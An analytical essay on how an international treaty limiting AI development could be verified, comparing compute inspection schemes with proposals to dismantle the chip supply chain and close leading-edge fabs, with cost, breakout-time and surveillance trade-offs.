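Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorted ten ways of detecting violations by how much access inspectors need. Some, such as satellite imagery, need little or none. Satellite images can show a data centre being built, and its cooling equipment gives a rough idea of its size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tried this on two sites, Khazna's data centre under construction in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The images contradicted some of what the companies had announced, which suggests that inspectors could use them to test official declarations. But analysts already knew about those sites, and finding an unknown one is harder. Images also can't show which chips are in a building or what they are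 being used for, and they would reveal little about a hall under a hydroelectric station.

Electricity use can also help inspectors find large sites. Nvidia's standard racks draw about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so a site with 100,000 chips needs at least 140 megawatts before cooling, and utilities would know about a customer of that size. A few hundred chips would be harder to notice, and a site with its own generator might not appear in a utility's records at all. Inside a declared data centre, power readings could also indicate what the chips are doing, because training tends to make thousands of them start and pause together. An owner could obscure that pattern with batteries or pointless calculations. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, in which the engineering firm describes its own work, lists power monitors among the supporting tools for verification.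 The firm was still developing its power analysis in 2026.

Inspectors could also check the location of chips remotely. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) distinguishes between controlling the movement of AI hardware and changing its design, and location checks combine the two. A server at a known location sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into the silicon and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Delays on the line can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

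The method fails if someone copies the key, and it gets no response from an unplugged chip. It also doesn't show what a chip is doing. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 suggested tracking the location of exported chips, and Digital Watch's *US pushes chip manufacturing to boost AI dominance* reports that companies such as Google already use similar methods. This is evidence that owners can track their own chips, but a rival government would need the method to work even when the owner is trying to defeat it.

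### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors could already check compliance with a treaty that required every AI chip to be off. Kokotajlo describes them going round data centres and touching the chips to make sure they are cold. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that existing methods would also be enough for a slowdown, if inspectors worked on site, questioned the staff and read the companies' data. Such inspectors could probably stop a company from hiding a large training run for long. But the best informants work for one side, and neither government would want the other's agents reading everything. Engineers are therefore trying to build chip-use verification that lets inspectors check a few agreed facts without revealing anything else.

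Kokotajlo's team thinks that limiting the amount of computing without seeing how it is used would go badly. They played about ten role-playing games that began with a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of them, the players restricted computing power in this way and made little progress on alignment over several years. A new US administration then removed the limits, and AI took over. These games are weak evidence, since the outcome depends on what the players already believe, but they explain why the plan requires so much openness.

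Plan A would require research sites to publish their logs as the work happens. Monthly inspections would leave a company four weeks to cheat between visits, and inspectors might mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. Rival companies, foreign governments and academics reading the logs would have both the expertise to spot dangerous training and a reason to complain about it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this part of the plan because people could learn which practices are dangerous and stop them.

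AI data centres that serve customers have to stay private, so the plan would make them unable to train large models. A very fast network links the racks to one another, and a second network carries users' questions and the answers. During training, the racks use the fast network to exchange updates to the model's parameters. Owners would remove the fast network, and inspectors would cap the speed of the second. Suppose the cap were 10 megabytes a second for each rack, which is ample for text. An update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a million megabytes, so it would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to send. An unrestricted training run might need one every ten seconds.

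Training methods that exchange less data would weaken the cap. Researchers have trained a 72-billion-parameter model by compressing updates 146-fold and sending them once every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion-parameter model, sending an update would take about 46 minutes after every five minutes of computing, and training would be only about ten times slower. Nobody has shown that it works at that scale. Services that produce video would need a higher cap, which would leave more room for cheating.

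Inspectors could add another obstacle by regularly wiping each rack's memory and reloading only approved models, so that nothing learned on a rack could accumulate there. This is far from practical. In an early test, Amodo's engineers needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack and left more than 100 terabytes of memory untouched. One Plan A author thinks moving the storage drives outside the rack could cut the time to about 43 minutes.

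### Re-running samples of the work

A more ambitious method is to record what a data centre does and rerun a small part of its computation. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for use between hostile states, explains how this could work on existing hardware. Network taps, simple devices attached to the cables, copy everything that goes in and out of the racks. The copies stay in the building, and the inspecting country receives only hashes, short strings of digits calculated from the data. If the owner later altered the data, the hashes would no longer match.

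The inspectors then pick some of the hashes at random. The owner has to load the corresponding records into an isolated set of computers, which run the same task again and compare the results. The computers report only what both countries have agreed to disclose, such as whether the output matched and whether the model was on an approved list. The list is needed because a match proves only that the owner ran the declared program, and someone still has to decide whether that program is permitted.

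Random sampling keeps this affordable. If inspectors repeat one task in every thousand, the chance of catching at least one of *k* forbidden tasks is

1 − 0.999ᵏ.

The chance of catching at least one forbidden task is about 10 per cent if there are 100 of them, 63 per cent if there are 1,000 and 95 per cent if there are 3,000. A large training run would involve far more than 3,000 tasks. The draft argues that a government cheating in secret would have to escape detection every time, because inspectors need to catch it only once. This assumes that the taps record all the traffic, which inspectors would have to confirm by checking the cabling.

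A rerun must also give exactly the same result, but on AI chips it often doesn't. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding them in a different order can change the last digit. One reader of the draft argued that making every training run and program exactly repeatable would mean re-engineering all the software and slow everyone's work, giving companies a reason to use unmonitored chips. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal loss of speed from repeatable training, and the American company Thinking Machines reports a loss of 5 per cent. Both companies designed their own systems for repeatability, and the slowdown could be greater elsewhere.

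Information could also leak in the other direction, since the inspecting country would want to use its own computers for the reruns. Engineers could limit how fast data escapes from them. At 1,000 bits a second, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but a 2,000-character description of a new training method could leak in 16 seconds. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the problem, because they let an owner prove that a calculation was correct without revealing what went into it. They are extremely slow at present. In one small experiment, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation, though random sampling would reduce the total computation here too.

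By late 2026 this technology was at the pilot stage. Amodo had set up a system of network taps and reruns on one rack of Nvidia H200s, a successor to the H100. A data centre with 100,000 chips has about 1,400 standard racks, and its owner might try to deceive the inspectors. The kits for making data centres unable to train were also unfinished. According to Plan A's list of further research, parts of this work are in progress and more is needed.

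### Tamper-evident hardware and guards

All these methods fail if somebody can secretly replace the equipment. Companies already use two chip technologies that offer some protection. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes attestation, in which a device proves to an outsider that it is, for example, a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. A related technology, confidential computing, creates a sealed area inside the chip and can prove which code is running there.

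They have an obvious weakness when used between rival governments, because China would have to trust an American company's keys. Nvidia could help an American data centre forge its reports, and researchers have repeatedly broken into such sealed areas. The draft design therefore never relies on a chip that both sides must trust. Each country supplies its own devices and checks the other's results, and the taps are so simple that they run no software.

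Tamper-evident seals would help inspectors spot interference, but the draft's author doubts that any seal will soon be secure against a capable state, and wants cameras, sensors and perhaps guards as well. Monitors would record everyone who entered and which machines they touched. Other sensors would detect radio or sound signals that might carry data out of the building. Some alarms would be false. A mismatched hash could result from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit, and a cheater could blame the software or a cosmic ray. The author recommends identifying the usual causes of false alarms and agreeing on an investigation procedure before the system goes into use.

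### Cost, preparation and odds

The equipment is cheap compared with what it would monitor. Kokotajlo estimates that developing it and making the first batch would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. For OpenAI's $32 billion site at Abilene, that would be $32 million to $320 million. The draft design has a looser target of below 10 per cent, and ideally below 1.

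Time may be a bigger problem than money. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme could have the new system working in 6 to 18 months, and Alexander says one to two years. In the scenario, governments have prepared in advance, so existing data centres can keep serving customers while new training stops for about six months in 2029. Without preparation, the chips would have to stay off until the system was ready, and would earn no income. Kokotajlo therefore wants companies to develop the equipment now and governments to fund it, or at least to announce that they may one day require it.

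The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo considers full research transparency probably the least likely part. Even if governments adopted the plan, he sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, most likely because a regulator approved an AI that was more dangerous than it seemed. A regulator can use inspections to see what a company is doing, but still has to judge whether that work is safe. He has also changed his mind about the order, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same.

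### The charge that it needs a surveillance state

Several critics said that tracking every AI chip would require a global panopticon. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* by comparing the proposed rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can read. Patients and doctors find this annoying, and it sometimes causes shortages, but few would call it a dystopia. He argues that chips should be easier to control because there are fewer factories and their owners are larger. He expects prices to rise by a few per cent, while the cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 per cent a year.

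Ordinary people would hardly notice the register. An H100 costs about $40,000, so phones and laptops don't contain them, and the plan would restrict consumer devices only if they became so numerous that someone could secretly combine enough of them to train a leading model. The US government has also required chipmakers to check some of their customers since January 2026, with little public protest. Alexander concedes one real loss of freedom, which is that after 2030 companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The plan would make companies publish their methods instead, but he worries that a government might adopt the ban without requiring publication.

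The comparison with Xanax works for the factories and the register, but less well for the checks inside data centres, because people tell chatbots things they would never tell a pharmacist. The draft design would record the traffic of entire data centres, including users' conversations, and keep it for later checks. Alexander says Plan A calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI. It is hard to see how inspectors could repeat a conversation the company had already deleted, unless the owner kept an encrypted copy or the checks took place almost at once.

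Inspectors would never see the conversations, because the data would stay in the building and only agreed answers would come out. But the draft also proposes letting governments change what the system looks for without installing new hardware, and suggests secret influence campaigns as one forbidden use. Two governments that agreed on a broad definition of influence campaigns could use the same equipment to look for political speech. Companies can already read their users' chats, as Alexander points out. OpenAI staff debated whether to report one user to the police months before that person killed eight people in Canada. Plan A would not introduce that kind of monitoring, but could make such monitoring much easier for governments to direct.

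The charge of authoritarianism is stronger against a permanent ban than against Plan A. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters could become dangerous, so inspectors would eventually have to look beyond big data centres. Alexander acknowledges that stopping this trend altogether could require measures that seem authoritarian, which is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two. A permanent ban would need either the extra surveillance or another way to keep small clusters harmless.

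## The proposal to dismantle the chip supply chain

One way to keep small clusters harmless is to remove the chips needed to build them. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal who runs the non-profit Evitable, wants governments to get rid of existing AI chips and the fabs that make them. Krueger (2026) expects AI to surpass people in every area in roughly five years and thinks human extinction could be more likely than not. He considers an international ban on more powerful AI the most important step, because other measures might reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level.

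Krueger made an early case for controlling chips in *USA Today* in January 2026. *A Radical Proposal* (2026), a news summary, describes the article as a call for international agreements to halt production of advanced AI chips. He went further that April in a blog post, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*.

### Buyouts, buybacks and checks on specialists

Krueger wrote the post after watching *The AI Doc*, a documentary that seemed to him to offer only two choices. Governments could spy on everything people do, or leave AI alone and risk terrorists using it to make biological weapons. Because progress in AI depends on enormous spending on hardware, he sees a third choice, in which governments stop that progress by removing the hardware.

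The United States and China would seriously commit to dismantling the chip supply chain and would have ways to check on each other. Krueger thinks their agreement might be enough to bring in other countries. Governments would buy out the companies that lost their business. They would also pay people to hand over chips that investigators had not found, perhaps at well above the market price. They might have to monitor people who had worked in the industry to keep anyone from starting again in secret.

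Krueger thinks the closures would be easy if governments wanted them, because the most important companies are in the United States or in places friendly to it. Besides TSMC and ASML, he names the German company Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines. He thinks Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind TSMC, and China's SMIC is further behind. He expects the United States to be harder to persuade than China, because it is ahead and racing to build superintelligence.

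The post leaves open how countries would check on one another, but the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains some suitable procedures. It would require oversight and a certificate each time AI chips are destroyed, and owners would need permission to salvage the parts. Without these rules, a country could report chips as scrapped and move them to a secret site. If a country chose to close or convert a fab, inspectors would oversee the work and then stop monitoring the plant. Scher and colleagues also point out that the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation, which would give Krueger's buyouts a legal basis in the United States.

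### Earlier arguments for controlling the fabs

The idea predates the current AI race. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asked whether governments could slow the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Branwen was thinking mainly of brain emulation, the simulation of a whole human brain on a computer, which would need enormous computing power. AI written from scratch might need much less, so slower chips would make it more likely to arrive before brain emulation. Today's AI turned out to need enormous computing power too, so Branwen's argument now applies to it.

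Branwen argued that regulators should look for an industry's chokepoint, which in computing is the fab. Many companies designed chips and countless products contained them, but fewer than 14 companies did most of the manufacturing. About 20 companies could make chips with the older 130-nanometre process, but only five could do so with the newer 22- or 20-nanometre processes. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and in 2017 the estimate for TSMC's next one was $20 billion, so the price had doubled roughly every five years.

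Branwen argued that restricting big fabs would slow progress, as regulators would want, even if companies built many small ones instead. Branwen's reasoning was that big fabs exist because they make each chip far more cheaply, so a shift to smaller ones would raise prices.

Another post, *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window*, made a similar case from the history of nuclear weapons. Even if governments stopped 99 per cent of physicists from working on a bomb, the other 1 per cent would be enough. But making the material for a bomb takes thousands of people from many industries, and a shortage of one component can delay them all. One weakness of the comparison is that the uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same, whereas the computation needed for an AI model of a given ability keeps falling.

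### Breakout time with and without chips

The main argument for dismantling the supply chain is that a government might sign a ban and later change its mind. Inspectors can report a violation, but they cannot stop it. A country that still has its data centres can begin a forbidden training run on the day it expels the inspectors.

Suppose superintelligence took 10²⁸ FLOP, about ten times as much as the largest training run so far. A country with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, might run them at 40 per cent of full speed. It would manage

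1.7 × 10⁶ × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second

and finish in just under six months. With a working fab it could add chips and finish sooner. In that time other governments would have to notice, agree on what was happening and make the country stop. Sanctions would probably be too slow, which would leave them with a choice between force and letting the project finish.

A country without chips or fabs would have to rebuild the industry before it could build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would make it much easier for others to intervene. Governments could spend years on diplomacy and sanctions before they had to consider force. A leader who knew that would also have less reason to break the treaty.

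But the estimate of a decade assumes that algorithms don't improve. If the computation needed kept falling threefold a year, it would be about 59,000 times lower after ten years. The 10²⁸ FLOP would have fallen to 1.7 × 10²³, which 16 H100s could perform in about ten months, and nobody would need a new fab. Progress would probably be slower, since researchers would have few chips on which to test ideas. Even so, a ban that removed the hardware would need something like the MIRI draft's restrictions on research, because the checks that Krueger describes cover only people who develop hardware.

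### Why MIRI's authors would keep the chips

Scher and colleagues raise the breakout argument against their own draft. They still chose inspection because it lets people keep using today's AI and because they think governments are more likely to accept it. They admit they may not have found the best balance. They think strong verification would be enough to stop a rogue state if governments were willing to enforce the treaty.

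That makes the draft depend on the threat of a fast response. It gathers chips into declared data centres partly because chips in known places are easier to disable, and a country that expects to lose its data centres has less to gain from cheating. This threat might deter a small country, but it is less convincing for the United States or China, because disabling either one's data centres could start a war. Governments would also have to stay willing to enforce the treaty through decades of elections and changes of leadership. Dismantling the supply chain would require much more of governments at the start, but afterwards they could respond to cheating more slowly.

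On the other hand, governments would surely accept inspection more readily than the closure of TSMC, and a treaty can lengthen breakout time only if they sign it. Inspection may also become less intrusive. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop chips that governments could monitor securely and remotely. The long rebuilding time would also be a drawback if researchers learned to control superintelligence, or if the danger proved smaller than people feared. A country that had dismantled everything would then have to wait for new fabs, while one with monitored data centres could resume work at once.

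### Whether dismantling needs less surveillance

Krueger says monitoring former chip specialists would not require "anything approaching mass surveillance". He has a good case on data centres, because if no AI chips were running, nobody would need to check how they were being used, and governments would have no inspection equipment to use against political speech.

Dismantling the existing chips still requires finding them, however, and gives owners more reason to hide them than inspection does. The MIRI draft would let a company that declares its chips keep using them, while Krueger's plan would take them away, which is why he suggests paying so generously. A high price might persuade a company or a smuggler, but not a government that wanted superintelligence more than money.

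The number of specialists is also large. *Slowing Moore's Law* reports that TSMC had more than 38,000 employees and Intel more than 104,000, far more than the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. Krueger gives a reason to think that governments could leave most of them alone. He says that no single employee knows how to make the most advanced chips, which is why Chinese spies have failed to copy TSMC. A few retired engineers could not build a secret fab, so investigators could look for large teams and purchases of specialised machines.

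The remaining concern is phones and laptops. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. Nobody could do that in secret. The largest training run so far on scattered machines was only about 0.1 per cent of the size of a leading one, and it used AI chips, so governments could ignore consumer devices for now. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the share needed would fall to between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent after three years. Dismantling would not prevent this unless it also limited ordinary chips, which would cost consumers much more.

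### What people would lose

Krueger argues that if AI hardware went back ten years, consumers would mainly lose AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much lately. This assumes that factories would keep making chips for phones and laptops. One reader asked whether Krueger meant to close TSMC entirely. The reader assumed not, but noted that Krueger also mentions closing mines, which suggested an end to every product that uses very pure silicon.

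The mines, at Spruce Pine in North Carolina, supply very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. Krueger mistakenly describes them as the source of most of the silicon in chips. Makers of ordinary chips and solar panels also need the crucibles, so closing the mines to stop AI would disrupt those industries too.

The unclear scope matters because the plan's two main attractions, a long breakout time and little loss to consumers, conflict. If TSMC kept its most advanced fabs open for phone chips, consumers would lose little, but the machines would remain, and a government that took over the plant could switch it to AI chips. Closing the fabs would make breakout time much longer but would also end the supply of the newest phone chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* expects "minimal impact on consumer hardware", but it would have the plants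 make other chips under supervision, so it depends on inspectors much as the MIRI draft does.

A treaty could try to close only the production lines that make AI chips, but those lines would be hard to define. Scher and colleagues say there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and they avoid drawing one by counting the total computing power of a cluster. Inspectors can do this in a data centre by adding up the chips, but a government can't use the same method to decide which factories to close. The category of advanced chips in their draft starts at the 28-nanometre process, which manufacturers introduced around 2011, so closing every plant in that category would do far more than undo ten years of progress.

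Losing AI would also be a bigger sacrifice than Krueger makes it sound. The MIRI draft would let OpenAI's billion or so users keep the models they have, while Krueger's plan would remove most of the chips that run those models. This is a small sacrifice to someone who expects extinction, but someone who puts the danger at 1 per cent, or thinks inspection would remove most of it, could reasonably reject the plan.

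Computing would probably become more expensive for everyone else too. Branwen expected restrictions on fabs to hurt buyers in poor countries and makers of cheap devices with small built-in processors, and warned that slower economic growth leads to deaths. *Slowing Moore's Law* therefore says that anyone who wants such restrictions would need a very solid case. Branwen considers only whether the restrictions would work and does not try to make that case.

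### The cost of waiting

Krueger warns that dismantling becomes less effective with time because more companies learn to make advanced chips, more chips go into use, and the models that people can run on leftover chips become more capable. At 3.3-fold a year, the world's computing capacity grows about elevenfold in two years. If investigators always missed the same small share of it, a two-year delay would leave about eleven times as much hidden computing power.

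Fabs may not spread as quickly as chips. Branwen's figures show manufacturing becoming more concentrated with each new process, because fewer companies could afford the next plant. If governments waited a few years, there might be almost as few leading-edge fabs to close but many more chips to collect.

Waiting would make inspection harder too, so Krueger's warning is a reason to hurry with either plan. He also fears that if governments wait, they might gradually extend surveillance as dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, or might bomb one another's data centres and start a world war after a sudden disaster that kills many people. Such a disaster could also create the political will that his plan now lacks, but by then governments would have many more chips to find.

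### ControlAI's objection to data-centre bans

Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on building data centres in the United States, and Krueger presents dismantling the chip supply chain as a step beyond that. ControlAI, which also wants superintelligence banned, opposes such a moratorium. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that governments should prohibit superintelligence itself and monitor what leads to it, such as computing power and today's AI models.

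Leahy and Alfour expect AI companies to get round a ban on new American data centres. The companies could build abroad, for example in the United Arab Emirates, use the data centres they already have, or spend the money on better algorithms. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the early language model GPT-2 may have cost $43,000 to train and that an equivalent model now costs about $73, nearly 600 times less.

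A worldwide agreement to remove chips and fabs would deal with the first two problems, because companies would have nowhere to move and no old data centres to fall back on. The argument about algorithms still applies, but the GPT-2 figures overstate it. They compare prices in dollars, so they partly reflect cheaper computing, and dismantling the supply chain would stop computing from getting cheaper.

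Leahy and Alfour also call a domestic ban unilateral disarmament. Armies use AI in war, biologists use it to study proteins, and programmers use it for most of their work, so a country that acted alone in giving up its data centres would weaken itself and have to hope that China followed. Under Krueger's plan, the United States wouldn't have to act alone, but it has more AI chips than any other country, so it would lose more even if the same rule applied to everyone.

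Leahy and Alfour want agreements whose rules take effect only once enough countries have joined. They would accept export controls against countries that build data centres above a certain size, so they do not object to limits on hardware as such. Krueger could use the same condition. The United States would promise to close its plants and give up its chips, but would not have to begin until China and the other chipmaking countries had made the same promise and let inspectors in.

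## What dismantling leading-edge chip factories would involve

A treaty that closed fabs would have to start with a list of them. The simplest way to make one is to count EUV machines, because today's leading-edge fabs depend on them and only ASML sells them. ASML shipped 48 in 2025 (vasudev-gm, 2026, *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates*). In July 2026, ASML said it could make about 65 standard machines that year (ASML, 2026). It plans to raise that capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and is looking into another 30 per cent for 2028, which would bring it to about 110 a year.

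The number of EUV machines already in use is less certain. The blog Live in the Future roughly estimates 280. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* reports that TSMC had 56 per cent of the world's total in 2024, and the same share of 280 would be nearly 160 machines. TSMC's share may be falling, since an analyst quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* expects it to get 38 of the 88 machines ASML delivers in 2027.

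An inspector could not afford to lose track of even one. ASML's current model can print 230 wafers an hour. Suppose it averages a third of that over a year, that each wafer passes through it 13 times, and that each wafer yields 30 working processors the size of an H100's, about half of what fits. The machine would then print

230 × 8,760 × ⅓ ÷ 13 × 30 ≈ 1.5 million processors a year,

almost as many as OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A hidden machine could not do this alone, because a fab needs many other kinds of equipment, but an inspector who found 279 machines out of 280 would still have a serious problem.

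### The fabs and the building sites

TSMC makes its newest chips, which it calls 2-nanometre, at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in Taiwan. Its 3-nanometre plants are at Tainan. A smaller number means a newer generation and no longer describes any measurement on the chip. In 2025 TSMC shipped roughly 15 million wafers of all generations.

*台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account by 张 of TSMC's October 2026 call with investors, reports that the company has nearly 20 plants under construction worldwide. TSMC plans 13 in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, including packaging plants. A treaty would therefore have to stop construction as well as production, or new fabs would replace the closed ones.

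TSMC's largest foreign site is in Arizona. According to a company statement copied on the forum SemiWiki, the first fab there began volume production at the end of 2024, builders had finished the second and started the third, and TSMC was applying for permits for a fourth. The second should reach volume production in the third quarter of 2027. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the planned total there to $265 billion.

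Samsung's most advanced fabs are in South Korea, and it has built another at Taylor, Texas. Intel's are in Oregon, Arizona and Ireland. Intel was the first to buy High-NA EUV machines, a newer type that prints finer patterns and costs up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). Memory makers' fabs should be counted too. SK Hynix has a High-NA machine at Icheon, South Korea, Tom's Hardware reports, and memory production accounted for 51 per cent of ASML's shipments in early 2026.

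Elon Musk wants to build a chip factory called Terafab, with Intel as a partner, to supply only his own companies, Tesla, SpaceX and xAI (Shilov, 2026, *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*). TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the capacity. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, insists that TSMC would have to run the plant, but Musk has written that "we will build and run the fab" (Duprey, 2026, *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab*). If Musk succeeds, a treaty would have to deal with an AI company that makes its own chips, so inspectors could no longer check the fab's sales records against an independent buyer's records.

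### Chips that share a production line

A government that wanted to close only AI chip lines would find few of them, because the same leading-edge processes also make other chips. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists phones, AI, cars and connected household devices among the uses of its 3-nanometre process. In July Wei told an analyst that ordinary server processors and AI chips use the same leading-edge technologies, and that TSMC works with its customers to allocate the wafers.

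TSMC doesn't list AI chips separately in its accounts either. Its "high-performance computing" category, which brought in 68 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, includes AI chips and the processors in servers and personal computers. Chips for phones brought in 21 per cent and chips for cars 4 per cent.

A treaty could instead ban whole generations of manufacturing processes. The table below shows how much of TSMC's wafer sales in that quarter each cut-off would have removed, and gives an example of an AI chip or graphics processor that companies have already made with the processes it would still allow.

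| Processes closed | Share of TSMC's wafer revenue | Nvidia chip still possible | Speed compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm and newer | 41% | B200 (2024) | More than double |
| 5 nm and newer | 69% | A100 (2020) | About a third |
| 7 nm and newer | 79% | V100 (2017) | About an eighth |
| 28 nm and newer | More than 79% | Graphics processors of 2010 | Less than 1/500 |

A ban on only the two newest generations of chipmaking technology would hurt phone makers without doing much to stop AI. Nvidia could still make the B200, which is faster than the H100. If the treaty also closed the 5-nanometre lines, a government that broke it would need about three times as many chips as with H100s, and much more electricity, but could tolerate this. To make new AI chips scarce, a treaty would have to close the 7-nanometre lines too, and phones would return to about the standard of 2017.

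The MIRI draft treaty uses a 28-nanometre line to decide which chips need special permission for export, not which fabs to close. Using the same line to close fabs would set phones back to about where they were in 2012 and end production of modern processors for laptops, servers and telephone networks. The line is probably less effective than the last row of the table suggests, because engineers now know how to build circuits specially for AI and could get more out of an old process than Nvidia did in 2010.

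Even so, production of most chips, by number, would continue. Roughly two-thirds of chips use technology introduced before 2005, according to an interview with Kumar (2026) in *The Endless Chip War*. These include many of the chips in cars, appliances and weapons. Kumar, who has worked in the chip industry for over two decades, warns that replacing these older chips with newer ones would mean redesigning hardware and software and recertifying the safety of aircraft, cars and medical devices. Manufacturers would face the same work if a treaty forced them to replace newer chips with older ones.

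Memory needs its own rule because memory makers name their generations differently. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron use related production lines for high-bandwidth memory and for the ordinary memory in laptops. A treaty could ban stacking memory chips but allow making them, which would leave the first step in producing high-bandwidth memory legal.

Packaging offers the best chance of restricting AI chips without restricting other chips. Phone processors don't need the type of packaging that joins an H100 to its memory, so a treaty could close those packaging lines and leave the fabs open. But companies can rebuild the lines quickly. Epoch AI cites estimates that TSMC's capacity for this type of packaging rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Intel also has a competing method, and Wei has welcomed it because TSMC cannot meet demand.

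### Six ways to take a fab out of use

No government has closed a leading-edge fab under a treaty, so the times in this table are rough estimates based on how companies build, equip and convert fabs.

| Method | Time to take effect | Main cost | Time to reverse | How an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End AI-chip orders | A few months | Lost AI sales | A few months | Watch designs, packaging and finished chips |
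| Stop selling and servicing machines | Expansion stops within months, output falls later | ASML's sales, then fewer chips of all kinds | Months, if ASML keeps its staff | Audit ASML's deliveries, spare parts and engineers' visits |
| Mothball the plant | Weeks to months | All the plant's sales, plus upkeep | Months to a year | Seal machines and monitor electricity and gas |
| Convert it to older chips | Months to two years | Less valuable output, new equipment | Months if the old machines stay, years if not | List the machines and test samples of the output |
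| Remove the machines | Months for a plant, years worldwide | The plant's sales and the machines' value | One to three years with stored machines, longer with new ones | Check serial numbers against storage or scrap records |
| Demolish the building | A year or two | The building and the clean-up | At least three to five years | Visit once, then use satellite images |

Ending AI orders would do the least damage to other industries, and the plant could keep earning money. This approach is similar to the inspection system in the MIRI draft. Every chip design needs its own photomasks, so inspectors could approve each set and check that nobody brought in others. But a government that expelled the inspectors could order new masks and have AI chips again within months, so this method does little to lengthen breakout time.

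Stopping sales and servicing would require very few governments, because the Dutch government could do much of it by refusing export licences to ASML. A year of shipments currently adds about 23 per cent to the estimated number of machines in use, and a ban would end that growth. The effect on existing machines is harder to predict. Service and upgrades brought ASML €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 30 per cent of its sales, so chipmakers depend on them. Without them, output would probably decline unevenly as parts wore out. Owners could delay the decline by taking parts from idle machines. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives a reuse rate of 90 per cent for returned parts, but ASML has specialist workshops to repair them.

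This method also affects every product made on the machines. If a fab lost a tenth of its machines, a government could maintain AI chip production and reduce only the supply of chips to phone makers.

Mothballing means stopping production but keeping the machines in working order. The owner would still have to clean the air, control the temperature and pay some of the staff. Mothballing suits governments that want to pause AI for a few years, or that don't trust each other enough to destroy anything at first. Inspectors could easily check that a fab was idle, because a working one uses far more electricity and gas. But mothballing has little advantage over ending orders for AI chips if a state can break the seals and call the engineers back.

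A plant converted to less advanced chips would keep its workers and go on making something useful, but it could later be converted back. TSMC is already converting capacity to more advanced chips. It is adapting 5-nanometre equipment for 3-nanometre chips, and it can move some capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes. The analyst quoted by Lapedus says it is even turning some 28-nanometre capacity at one plant, Fab 15, over to 3-nanometre chips. An inspector would therefore need proof that the EUV machines were gone, not just that the plant had switched products.

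A converted plant might also struggle to find customers. Wei said in July that demand for older chips was fairly weak, apart from image sensors and chips that control electrical power. Power chips are scarce partly because AI data centres need so many, and a ban on AI would reduce that demand. TSMC is closing two old plants, Fab 2 and Fab 5, and will use the space to support its leading-edge work, a kind of reuse that a treaty would have to forbid.

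Removing the machines is the first of these methods that would make breaking the promise slow, because a 165-ton machine can't be reinstalled quickly. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025 for €11.6 billion, or about €240 million each. At that price, replacing the estimated 280 in use would cost about €68 billion. ASML installs and maintains the machines, so its records would give inspectors a good starting list to compare with what they found in each plant.

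Governments would then have to decide what to do with the machines. If they stored the machines under guard, they could reopen the fabs once researchers learned to control superintelligence, but a government that seized the store could also use the machines to reopen fabs. Keeping a country's machines on another country's territory could reduce that risk, much as Plan A would do with new data centres. Scrapping the machines would make breakout slower and the decision much harder to reverse.

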